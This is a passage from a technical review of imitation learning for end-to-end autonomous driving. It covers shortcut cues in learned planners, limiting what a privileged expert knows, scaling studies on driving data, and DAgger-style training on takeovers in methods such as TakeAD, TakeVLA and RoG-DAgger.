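They agree that more data will not help when the policy cannot observe the cause of the driver's action. Suppose the driver brakes for a pedestrian whom a windscreen pillar hides from the camera. The brake light is then the best predictor of braking in the images, however many recordings there are. Spencer and colleagues accept that such a hidden cause would defeat cloning even with unlimited data. More expert labels would not help either, because the policy still could not see the pedestrian without another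 camera.

For most driving cues, adding situations to the training data seems better than removing inputs, since speed and history are misleading in some moments and necessary in others. The policy in *PlanT 2.0*, which did not receive its own speed as an input, appeared to infer it from the speed limit. In a test with a pedestrian crossing, raising the limit moved the policy's planned stopping point closer to her. A car that was already going slowly might therefore stop slowing down, or even accelerate, to follow the braking pattern it had learned. Keeping speed as an input and adding recordings in which a stopped car sets off again would address the inertia problem without this side effect, provided the new recordings cover the situations the policy reaches.

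### Shortcuts in recent planners

The PlanT 2.0 policy receives a list of objects and their exact positions instead of camera images, so researchers can move or delete one object and see how the plan changes. It performs well by ordinary measures, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive and 83.8% of routes completed cleanly.

In one scene, roadworks block the car's lane and the policy correctly steers around them. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the policy still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the roadworks in place but removed the cones, it planned a path straight into the warning sign. Every roadworks site in its training data had cones, so the policy had learned to react to cones rather than to a blocked lane.

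Another cue was the car's angle. The simulated expert overtook only when the oncoming lane was clear, so in the data the lane was always clear when the car was turned. The researchers rotated the policy's car in four scenes with oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to a normal driving speed, although the oncoming lane was still occupied.

In a third test, a misleading cue and feedback together lead to a collision. A parked car pulls out in this scenario, and the policy learned to brake before the car moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of parked vehicles. CARLA bases the parked car's start time on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delays the start. The policy then gets closer to the car while it is still parked than the expert ever did. At less than 6 metres, it plans to drive on at 36 kilometres per hour and hits the car as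 it pulls out.

These tests used simulated scenes and perfect object positions. *PlanT 2.0* argues that the findings probably carry over to camera-based policies in CARLA, because most of the faults come from the training data and expert that both kinds of policy share. Some faults may be specific to CARLA's repetitive scenarios.

Some evidence also comes from real recordings. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined SparseDrive, a trained end-to-end planner, without changing it. They removed one detected object at a time from the planner's internal representation and measured how far the plan moved. They compared this with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based on its type, its distance from the car's path and the time to a possible collision.

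On average, physically relevant objects changed the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object changed it as much as a relevant one. Some of the irrelevant objects' influence may be sensible caution, because the physical estimate of relevance is open to question. A parked van beside the road may count as irrelevant because the car will not hit it, but a careful driver slows down in case the van hides a pedestrian.

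Newer designs are meant to prevent shortcuts during training. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) separates the part of the network that interprets the scene from the part that uses the car's own motion, the cue that let a network without cameras score well on nuScenes. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to average over typical driving contexts, so that a familiar kind of street, for example, has less influence on the plan. Both papers report less reliance on misleading cues.

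Adding a language model to the policy doesn't remove this problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that ordinary driving scores cannot show whether such a model drives better because it has identified causes or because it has learned new shortcuts from language.

### Why ordinary tests miss these cues

A held-out recording usually contains the same misleading cues as the training data, because the same drivers and cars produced both. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the suspect objects in SparseDrive, the standard measure of its error against the human path changed by less than 0.1 metres. An engineer could not have told from that measure whether the planner depended on those objects.

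Closed-loop tests catch cues that fail as soon as the policy takes control, such as the brake light, but they miss a reliance on cones if every simulated roadworks site has them. Road testing has the same weakness when exceptions are rare. If one site in a thousand has no cones, a policy that relies on them has about a 90% chance of driving through 100 sites without meeting the exception (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). The exception might be a site where a lorry has just knocked the cones over and workers are still in the lane.

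To expose a misleading cue, a test has to change that cue while keeping everything the driver should respond to the same, as the tests on PlanT 2.0 did. Engineers can test only for cues they have thought of, and a network trained on millions of recordings may have learned others.

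## What the demonstrations leave out or get wrong

A policy can also drive badly because of problems with the demonstrations it learned from. The expert may have used information that the policy doesn't receive, had bad habits, or never met a situation that the policy will face.

### Why a better driver can be a worse teacher

Most of the CARLA policies described so far learned from a privileged expert, a program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator. Researchers first build an expert that drives well, then train a network to reproduce its driving from sensor data, an approach they call "learning by cheating". In early work, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a better expert led directly to a better learner. Once the experts did well on benchmarks, most researchers stopped changing them, and the learners levelled off well below their experts.

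Suppose a privileged expert, which reads pedestrians' positions from the simulator, approaches 100 parked vans at 10 metres per second, and each of five vans hides a pedestrian. The expert brakes to a stop for those five before any camera could capture the pedestrian, and passes the other 95 at full speed. The camera images look the same in all 100 cases, so a network that minimises squared error will learn the average target speed, 9.5 metres per second. One that minimises absolute error will learn the median, 10, as if there were no pedestrians. A human driver can't see through vans and slows down a little for all of them, but the expert doesn't need to, so its demonstrations leave out this caution.

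The expert's exact knowledge of other cars' speeds causes a similar problem. If an oncoming car is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, the expert has four seconds to turn across its path. The turn takes 3.5 seconds, so the expert goes. A network that copies such turns has to estimate the oncoming car's speed from its sensors. If it estimates 10 metres per second when the true speed is 12, it makes the same turn, and the oncoming car hits it after 3.3 seconds.

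### Limiting what the expert knows

For LEAD, Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert that TransFuser++ and SimLingo learned from. The new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, and accounts for the weather and time of day when estimating what the learner could detect. Speed-limit signs are visible only now and then, so the expert drives at the limit or at the speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even if its exact calculations predict no collision. It also slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

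The researchers then recorded the same amount of driving in the same places, retrained TransFuser++ on it, and then changed how the network receives the route. The table gives the driving scores after each step, averaged over three training runs. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| None (original expert) | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
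| Expert limited to what the learner can observe | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Target point supplied earlier in the network | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Training on the new expert's demonstrations raised the policy's long-route score by about half, with the same network and the same quantity of data. The two experts themselves drove about equally well. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive the new one scored 96.8 and the original 97.0. The comparison introduces all the restrictions at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Moving from one target point to three clearly helped on Bench2Drive, but on the long routes the gain is within the variation between training runs.

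The full TransFuser v6 system scored 95 on Bench2Drive. Only part of its lead over older policies comes from the expert, because it also had nearly twice as much data, more sensors and, in its best version, a larger image network.

Hiding the pedestrian from the expert removes the contradictory labels, but it doesn't make the expert slow down for vans. Someone also has to write a rule for that, as the researchers did for night and rain.

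### Target-point bias

Target-point bias is a policy's tendency to steer hard for the next point on the route regardless of traffic. In the training data the expert's path nearly always leads to that point, so heading for it gives a low loss. TransFuser++ made this bias worse by feeding the target point in at the very end of the planner, through a small recurrent network with only 64 internal values, where the point's coordinates easily outweighed the information about the scene. Nguyen and colleagues removed this network and supplied the point earlier.

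Infractions generally became rarer, but the car left its route more often. The bias had, by accident, been pulling the car back towards the next target point whenever it drifted off the route. The training data contained only driving on the route, so the policy had no examples of how to return without that pull. The old correction was also risky because the target point influenced the steering but not the speed, so the car could turn sharply back towards its route at a speed meant for going straight.

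A policy can also give too little weight to its route. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes BevAD, a camera-based policy that receives commands instead of target points. BevAD sometimes fails to follow a command to change lanes and then takes the wrong exit. The researchers suggest adding target points but note that the policy would then depend more on knowing its precise position on the map. If that position were off by the width of a lane, a policy with a strong bias toward target points would steer the car into the wrong lane.

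### Human drivers as teachers

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would help with human demonstrations. Human drivers don't have the simulator's perfect information, but they act on things that a car's sensors may miss. A driver may slow down because she heard a siren or remembers that children cross there after school. Engineers can rewrite an expert program, but with human recordings they can only add sensors or find and remove the clips in which the driver's reason is missing from the data.

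Recorded drivers also break rules. Suppose half the drivers on a street keep to the limit of 50 kilometres per hour and half do 58. Training with squared error gives a policy that drives at 54, while a policy that reproduces the full range of speeds does 58 half the time. In the earlier example of the pedestrian who steps out 16 metres ahead, a car doing 50 can just stop in time if it brakes at once, but one doing 58 hits her at about 21 kilometres per hour.

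At a stop sign with no traffic in view, some drivers slow to walking pace and roll through. The recording contains the car's speed but usually not the driver's glances to each side. A network trained on such clips can learn to roll through without learning to check first, especially if the crossing road was empty in nearly all of them.

Drivers can differ without breaking any rule, as when one pulls out ahead of a bus and another waits behind it. The theory of compounding error showed that a learner can need many more demonstrations when the expert acts differently in the same situation.

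Driving customs and laws also vary by place. Most US states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but Germany allows it only at lights with a green-arrow sign. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used NVIDIA recordings from more than ten countries. A policy trained on such a mixture has to infer which local rule applies, and the camera view of a junction may not show enough to do so.

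### Choosing which driving to copy

Developers deal with these faults partly by choosing whose driving to use. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo's research networks only on recordings of safety drivers, the people behind the wheel of test cars, driving entirely by hand. They also removed duplicates and filtered for valid, interesting and varied segments.

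That choice covers only the driving of Waymo's own cars. The networks also learned to predict the road users around them, and Waymo did not choose those drivers. In a side experiment, networks trained without the Waymo car's own path could still predict it reasonably well, and ten miles of watching others were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstration. Watching other cars is a cheap way to collect data, but it gives the developer less control over the quality of the driving.

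Removing bad clips is the most direct method, and NVIDIA's annotators did this for Alpamayo-R1. But a filter for unsafe driving can discard a correct emergency stop, because hard braking with a tiny gap ahead looks dangerous. Filters can have side effects even when the driving is safe. Kieto dropped short stretches of simulated driving in which the steering direction was mixed, and acknowledges that this removed some of the moments when the car enters a turn.

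Other developers keep the recordings but change how much of each kind the network trains on. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sort recordings into groups, estimate how much adding data from each group would improve a test score, and repeatedly add data from the most useful group. Their method beat the other selection methods they tried, with up to 80% less data. The score combines measures of how well the network follows driving rules, so whoever designs the score indirectly decides which recordings the network learns from.

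Scores can also contain trade-offs between values. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study by the carmaker Li Auto and Chinese academics, gives safety and efficiency 25% each of its overall simulation score, rule-following 20%, and comfort and navigation 15% each. A policy can therefore offset a ten-point loss for breaking rules with an eight-point gain for efficiency. In Waymo's simulation tests, a run counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or if it travels much further or much less far than the human driver did, which makes Waymo's safety drivers the standard for good driving. Engineers setting up these experiments are making judgements about how a car should treat other people.

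### When careful drivers break a rule

A careful driver will cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, and may roll through a stop sign on an empty road. An imitation loss treats both as actions to copy, so the developer has to decide whether the policy should do either.

A car that strictly obeys traffic rules blocks the road if it waits behind a stopped lorry, and may cause a crash if it surprises the drivers behind it. In simulation, Holtz and colleagues found that one version of their planner completed 1.6% less of its routes because it was less likely to commit an infraction to make progress. Even so, the LEAD expert never exceeds the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

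What most careful drivers do is weak evidence of what a policy should do. Those drivers rely on checks that the policy may not make, and they can each respond differently to an unusual junction. A carmaker installs the same policy in every car, so if a habit is harmless at most junctions but harmful at a few, every car will repeat it at those few.

There is still a good case for passing the lorry, because the car can't otherwise continue and its sensors can detect whether the oncoming lane is clear. Rolling through the stop sign saves a couple of seconds and depends on a check that is barely visible in the recordings. A developer can defend copying the pass but should remove or correct the examples of rolling stops, even if they are common among good drivers.

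### How many dangerous moments a dataset holds

Even perfect drivers leave gaps in the training data, because careful people rarely get into danger. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Waymo test set of rare, safety-critical scenes that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At that rate, Baniodeh and colleagues' 447,000 hours of driving would include at most about 134 hours of such scenes, or 48,000 scenes of ten seconds each. Zheng and colleagues' 30,000 hours would include at most about nine hours.

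These figures are rough. Waymo's filter for interesting segments may have raised the share, and most safety-critical scenes are not near-collisions, so there are probably far fewer near-collisions.

The number of relevant examples also falls quickly as the situation becomes more specific. If one in a hundred of those 48,000 scenes showed a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, there would be 480 examples. In Naumann and colleagues' recordings, 9% of the driving was at night and 5% was on snow or ice. If the same shares applied here and were independent, the largest of these datasets would contain about two examples at night on snow or ice.

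Adding examples of a rare situation can substantially reduce a policy's errors in it. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of scene that their network handled poorly and raised their share of a training set fixed at 2 million demonstrations. For joining a main road from a side road, an increase from 643 to 2,569 examples cut the average path error from 0.786 to 0.593. For a type of lane change, an increase from 4,972 to 21,836 examples cut it from 0.788 to 0.529.

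A network may also handle a rare situation by combining what it learned from more common ones. The same researchers removed two types of scene from the training data, including steering around an obstacle at motorway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations, the network predicted these scenes worse than similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference was much smaller, and for the motorway obstacle it disappeared. The network had apparently combined fast driving with avoiding obstacles at low speed. All of these results measure distance from the human driver's path in recordings, so they don't show that the car would have avoided the obstacle.

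### Whether more data makes a policy drive better

More training data reliably reduces prediction error on recorded driving. Zheng and colleagues trained on sets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations and found that the error was proportional to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188. At that rate, doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

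The closed-loop results, from 100 scenes rebuilt from recordings, did not follow this pattern. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, while rule-following rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The closed-loop scenes did not fully match those in the open-loop test, which may explain some of the difference.

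Naumann and colleagues got a sharper contrast with 16 to 8,192 hours of data. For their smaller network, the error in the predicted position three seconds ahead followed

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396)

where h is the number of hours and the error at 16 hours counts as 1. At 8,192 hours this gives 0.58. Unlimited data would bring it down only to 0.543, about 7% lower, and the researchers estimate that a 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours. A larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so the limit depends on the network as well as the data.

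They then had the networks drive in a simulator, on two highway scenes with very little traffic. The average distance before the car left the drivable area grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre, even with 32 times as much data. A larger planner did not help, nor did varying the training images to make the network less sensitive to differences between real and simulated images. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the policy reaching situations it never trained on.

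Waymo's study is the largest and most optimistic. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks, with up to 118 million parameters, and increased network size, data and computing power together. The best way to use ten times the computing power was to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers then adapted the networks to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations, in which some of the other road users could react. Failures fell as computing power rose, much as prediction error had.

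This result doesn't establish that camera-based policies crash less with more data. The networks received the positions of road users, lane lines and traffic lights from Waymo's perception system, so they were not end-to-end policies. The failure count combines collisions with runs in which the car merely made more or less progress than the human. Both error and failures seemed to be approaching a lower limit. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

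Part of the disagreement may come from whether a network predicts one path or several. Holtz and colleagues trained two versions of their planner in CARLA, one that predicted a single best plan and one that used diffusion to represent several possible plans. They trained each on five sets of scenes, each set about twice as large as the one before. Both versions drove better with each doubling, but beyond about 8,000 scenes the single-plan version improved more slowly, while the diffusion version kept improving at the same rate. Naumann and colleagues' network also predicted a single path, whereas Waymo's assigned probabilities to many possible movements. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that this explains their different results, but a plateau in a single-path network is not good evidence that imitation learning in general has stopped benefiting from more data.

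Some results support the case for more data. With the extra scenes, BevAD's rate of clean routes on Bench2Drive rose from 55% to 73%, and it learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise reports that imitation policies drove better on unseen simulated scenes as their training sets grew, although policies trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions.

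Other changes can matter as much as the amount of data. When Holtz and colleagues compressed the planner's overhead view of the scene in an earlier version of BevAD, its share of clean routes rose from 36% to 57% with the same data, while its error on recordings hardly changed. Even with the larger dataset, BevAD ran a red light in 19% of its failed runs.

More recordings help most when they add situations missing from the training data. They don't correct a bad habit that most of the drivers share, and they add few examples of a car getting back on course. Naumann and colleagues suggest creating such examples from moments when the policy itself is about to leave the road.

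## Training on the learner's own mistakes

Developers can give a policy examples of getting back on course in two ways. They can alter recordings of good driving so that the car appears to have gone off course, or they can let the policy drive until it goes off course and have an expert show what to do from there.

### Made-up deviations

The version of ALVINN that learned from a human driver used altered images. A program turned each camera image into 15 training examples, the original and 14 copies shifted or rotated as if the van stood off-centre or at an angle. Each copy needed its own steering label. Pomerleau computed it from what the driver was actually doing, by taking the point ahead that the driver was steering towards and finding the arc that would lead the displaced van to that same point. If the point is L metres ahead of the van and d metres to one side, the curvature of the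 arc is

1/r = 2d / (L² + d²)

Suppose the driver holds the wheel straight and the point is 20 metres ahead. In a copy shifted as if the van stood half a metre to the left, the point lies half a metre to the right, so the label is a right-hand curve with a radius of about 400 metres.

ALVINN learned while the person drove, which caused a further problem. Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* describes how a long right turn filled the recent data with right turns, and the network then tended to steer right. To keep a balance of steering directions, ALVINN used a buffer of 200 images. New examples replaced old ones 15 at a time, for instance those on which the network already had the lowest error.

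NVIDIA's 2016 system got its off-centre views from two real cameras, one on each side of the car's central camera. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* explains that their images match what the central camera would record if the car had moved sideways in its lane. Bojarski and colleagues produced further shifts and rotations by warping the images, and set each label to the steering that would bring the car back to its proper position and heading in two seconds. The engineers chose this recovery time, so the network learned a recovery that no human had driven.

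Both methods cover only errors of position and heading, within the range of shifts the engineers picked. Warping also treats the ground as flat, so anything above it, such as another car, looks distorted. Neither method covers errors of timing. If a policy brakes half a second late for a pedestrian, the car is in the right place in its lane but going too fast, and shifting a camera image sideways can't show that.

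Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, applied the idea to whole paths at Waymo. A perception system first turns the sensor data into an overhead drawing of the scene, so their network isn't end-to-end in the sense used here. With this drawing, deviations are easy to create, because a program can redraw the scene from any position. The program displaced the car at one moment of a recorded drive and fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the displaced position, to the original end. The part of the path from the displaced position onward became the label.

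An invented path may itself cross a kerb or clip a parked car, and imitation alone would teach the network to do the same. Bansal and colleagues therefore added other losses to the imitation loss. One grows with the overlap between the car's predicted position and the recorded positions of other road users, and another with the part of the car that leaves the road. These added losses depend on the deviations, because a careful driver's recordings contain almost no collisions to penalise. The team had found plain behaviour cloning inadequate even with 30 million examples. The network trained with the deviations and added losses later drove a real car.

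However, the other road users stay on their recorded paths and don't react to the displaced car. The deviations are also random, whereas a trained policy makes particular mistakes in particular places, which developers can find only by letting it drive.

### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, works as follows.

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
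2. Let the current policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action it would take there.
4. Add the labelled situations to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

The learner drives the car and the expert only supplies labels, so the data accumulates situations that result from the learner's errors. After N rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

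Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

The symbols are those of the earlier bounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The new symbol, ε_N, is the error rate of the best single policy the network could represent, measured over all the situations reached in the N rounds. O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T. With u = 20 and T = 600, as in the earlier example, and ε_N = 0.001, the main term is again 12 steps off course. If the network is too small to fit both the expert's corrections and normal driving, and ε_N is 0.01, the main term is 120 steps.

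In the proof, each round tests a new policy by measuring its error in the situations it drives into, which no one had labelled when it was trained. Because every policy trains on the data from all earlier rounds, the average error over many rounds approaches ε_N. At least one policy must do no worse than this average, and that policy has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which recordings of the expert alone can't ensure.

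The theorem needs conditions that driving networks don't meet. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl around a single lowest point as the policy changes, and a deep network's loss doesn't have this shape. The theorem also assumes unlimited driving in each round, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, which is 12,000 in the example before counting constants.

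In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, training on extra laps driven by the human did not reduce how often the learned controller fell off the track. DAgger instead added one lap of labelled driving per round. After five rounds the controller almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

In Super Mario Bros., the learner spent much of its early play stuck against the same obstacles, which filled the data with near-identical situations. Ross and colleagues could reduce this by letting the expert make some of the decisions during data collection, halving the expert's share each round. The average distance travelled rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem with a simulated humanoid robot, whose early runs were so poor that labelling them could be less useful than adding noise to the expert's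 actions.

### Two rounds on a drifting car

In the earlier example, the car's learned policy lets an offset of 20 centimetres grow by 20% every second. The expert would halve the offset within the next second, wherever the car is. In the first round, the policy drives, the car drifts left, and the expert labels each position without touching the controls. The developers add these examples to the original recordings and retrain the policy.

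The new policy steers the car back from the left. But the new examples all show a car heading away from the centre, so none shows when to straighten up on the way back. The car overshoots and ends up 30 centimetres to the right of the centre. The policy has no examples there, so the car drifts again, and the expert labels this second drift too.

| Seconds after the drift begins | Round 1: offset to the left | Expert's label | Round 2: offset to the right | Expert's label |
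|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 cm | 10 cm right | 30 cm | 15 cm left |
| 2 | 29 cm | 14 cm right | 43 cm | 22 cm left |
| 4 | 41 cm | 21 cm right | 62 cm | 31 cm left |
| 6 | 60 cm | 30 cm right | 90 cm | 45 cm left |
| 8 | 86 cm | 43 cm right | | |

After two rounds, the data contains corrections on both sides of the centre. A third round might reveal that the car now weaves gently about the centre, and the expert's labels would show how to damp the weaving.

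### Why this is hard on a real road

The car in the table crossed the lane marking at 85 centimetres in both rounds, while the expert only recorded corrections. Letting this happen is harmless in a simulator but irresponsible next to oncoming traffic.

A human expert would also give poor labels. People steer by feedback. A driver turns the wheel a little, sees and feels the car respond, and adjusts. Under DAgger the learner controls the car, so the expert's steering has no effect. If she turns gently to the right and the car keeps drifting left, she will probably turn further, and the recorded label becomes too strong. If she labels still images afterwards instead, she loses even the sense of motion. An expert program has neither problem because it calculates its action from the car's position and speed. This is one reason most driving research with DAgger takes place in simulators.

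On real roads, the nearest equivalent is the takeover, in which a safety driver watches the policy and takes the wheel when something goes wrong. The car then records her good driving from a situation the policy created. Her actions are sound labels because she feels the car respond to them, and she also prevents the crash.

But a takeover records the safety driver's correction and not always its cause. Suppose the policy moves too close to the centre line before a bend, and two seconds later the driver has to swerve to avoid an oncoming lorry. Training on the recording teaches the policy to swerve for lorries, but not to keep away from the centre line before the bend, because those two seconds contain only the policy's own actions, with no label for what it should have done. The driver may also have taken over out of caution when the policy would have handled the situation safely, or because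 of something in the mirror that the cameras missed. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to this kind of training, since it assumes that the expert labels all the situations the learner reaches, not just those after a takeover.

### TakeAD and TakeVLA

Companies routinely log takeovers, but researchers lack public data on them, so Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *TakeAD*. Their six-camera policy drove in CARLA while the privileged expert PDM-Lite calculated its own actions in the background. PDM-Lite took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. The team discarded takeovers in which the expert crashed, left the route or got stuck, and kept about 5,800 to 8,600 samples from each of five rounds.

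Each round of training had two steps. The policy first imitated the expert on all the data collected so far, as in DAgger. It then trained on preferences, with the expert's action a_E as the better choice and the policy's own most probable action a_L as the worse one:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(a_E | o) / π(a_L | o)) − γ)

Here π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives action a for observation o, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants. The loss falls as the expert's action becomes more probable relative to the mistake. In the first round, imitation alone raised the share of Bench2Drive routes completed cleanly from 25.4% to 29.8%, preferences alone to 33.2%, and the two together to 34.9%. Liu and colleagues think imitation makes the right action more likely but doesn't do enough to suppress the wrong one.

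The share reached 40.8% after four rounds and then stopped rising. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network they started from, which detects traffic lights as objects but does not recognise their colour. More corrections at junctions cannot make up for that. Although the policy drove better, its average distance from the expert's path on recordings rose from 0.87 to 0.91 metres.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the policy about the time before the takeover. Their method, TakeVLA, uses the sentence that SimLingo generates before its path. PDM-Lite takes over for 2.5 seconds if the policy fails to slow down behind another car, if a collision is less than a second away at constant speed, or if the car gets stuck in dense traffic. The second before each takeover contains no expert driving to copy, so the researchers label it only with words.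 A program writes a warning that fits the reason for the takeover, such as an instruction to stop at once to avoid a collision, and the network trains on this sentence with the path loss switched off. The researchers hope that an earlier warning will lead to an earlier change of path. A short stage of reward-based training follows.

The first round shows what each part contributed. Average time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the closing speed, averaged over encounters.

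| Training data or step, added one after another | Driving score | Clean routes | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SimLingo) | 84.8 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Takeovers | 86.2 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| More urgent wording | 86.7 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| Warnings before the takeover | 87.3 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| Reward-based stage | 87.8 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

Nearly all of the gain in clean routes came from the takeovers. The early warnings mostly made the car keep a larger margin. A larger average margin is weaker evidence of safety than fewer close calls would be, because the average can rise when the car leaves more room in easy encounters.

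Two more rounds brought the score to 89.7 and clean routes to 73.7%, but the average time to collision hardly changed after the first round. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because the expert reacts to things the policy's front camera can't see. The takeovers for stuck cars had a clearer effect. With SimLingo's hand-written rule for creeping forward switched off, the trained policy completed 68.2% of routes cleanly, compared with 55.5% for the original.

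The policy did best when new data from takeovers and warnings made up a fifth of its training samples, and worst when it made up all of them. Similarly, ALVINN lost its ability to turn left during a long right turn.

### RoG-DAgger: checking the expert's labels

A warning such as "slow down" doesn't specify how much the policy should slow or where it should steer. The obvious improvement is to ask the expert for a full plan at each moment before the takeover. In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, tested whether such plans would have prevented the crash.

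One study let SimLingo drive on training routes until it collided, then had the expert, PDM-Lite, produce a plan for every frame from the two seconds before each collision. In 29.6% of these 9,565 frames, the expert's plan was still predicted to end in a collision. The share was 43.2% for frames from the last second alone, but only 0.5% for frames after the takeover.

These figures come from a simplified model of motion and are counts of frames, not crashes. A plan that brakes hard and still hits something may also be much better than what the policy was doing. But a developer who assumed that a near-perfect driver gives near-perfect labels would still have trained the policy on thousands of plans that didn't work.

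Zhong and colleagues give three reasons. The expert, PDM-Lite, follows a route fixed in advance and responds to danger by braking, so it never steers around anything at the last moment. It may also receive control too late, and its plan may depend on a road user that the policy's camera can't see. Their method, RoG-DAgger (rollout-guided DAgger), addresses all three.

#### Choosing the plan

The method predicts a plan's outcome by simulating a short rollout. At each step, the simulation applies the same steering and speed control as the real policy, including its rule for full braking, and moves the car according to simple equations of motion. It assumes that other road users keep their current controls.

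If the rollout shows that full braking on the original path avoids the collision, that is the label. Otherwise, the program shifts the path sideways near the predicted collision, away from the other road user's direction of travel. It tries shifts in steps of 20 centimetres, up to 3 metres, and rejects any that leave the permitted lane area. Outside junctions, it combines each shift with braking to a stop. Inside a junction, where stopping may block crossing traffic, it also tries half and a quarter of the current speed. It starts with the highest speed and the smallest shift, and accepts the first combination whose rollout has no collision. A junction allows up to 45 combinations, and if none works, the label is full braking on the original path.

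In one example, SimLingo turns left across oncoming traffic, and the rollout predicts a collision almost at once. The expert moves the path half a metre to the right at half speed, then shifts it again, by 90 centimetres, and the oncoming car passes.

#### Choosing the moment

If the expert takes over too early, the policy misses the situations it most needs to learn from, and if the expert waits too long, there is no recovery left to demonstrate. Zhong and colleagues aim for the point of no return, the last moment at which some plan still avoids the collision. The policy keeps control as long as full braking would be enough. After that, the rule depends on how soon the collision is predicted. If it is less than a second away, the expert takes over, and brakes if no plan works. If it is between 1 and 1.5 seconds away, the expert takes over only if a shifted plan works in two of four consecutive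 frames.

Takeovers of this kind prevent failures, but the method needs to label the moments leading up to them. The researchers therefore collected data in two runs. In one, the policy drove until it committed an infraction, and they kept the two seconds before it, labeled with checked plans, and the two seconds of recovery after it. In the other, the expert took over near the point where an infraction became unavoidable, and they kept only the data from after the takeover. In both runs, the expert also took over when the car had stood still for ten seconds and the expert would have driven on.

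The expert ignores road users outside the policy's camera view, as in LEAD, and the researchers dropped frames from before a collision if the other vehicle wasn't yet visible. This left about 51,000 samples, 27% of them from before a takeover. More than a third of the samples from takeovers near the point of no return came from cases where the search had found no safe plan. Zhong and colleagues then trained SimLingo for a few hours on a mixture in which three-quarters of the samples were new, compared with the fifth that worked best for TakeVLA. The two projects' data differ too much to tell which share is better in general.

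#### Results

Zhong and colleagues replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one before training the policy. On Bench2Drive, the training raised the driving score by 3.8 points, from 86.6 to 90.3, and the share of clean routes by about 7 percentage points, from 66.4% to 73.5%. The final driving score is 5.3 points higher than that of the original SimLingo, which scored 85.1 with 67.3% of routes clean.

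On the 2-kilometre routes of Longest6 v2, the policy's score doubled from 22 to 44, and the distance it completed rose from 70% to 88%. The policy improved by learning from a weaker driver, since the restricted expert scored 55 on these routes and PDM-Lite, the original expert, scored 73. The gap between the policy and its teacher shrank from 51 points to 11. TransFuser v6 scored 62 without training on its own mistakes, though it used more sensors and a different expert, so careful choice of the original demonstrations can achieve at least as much.

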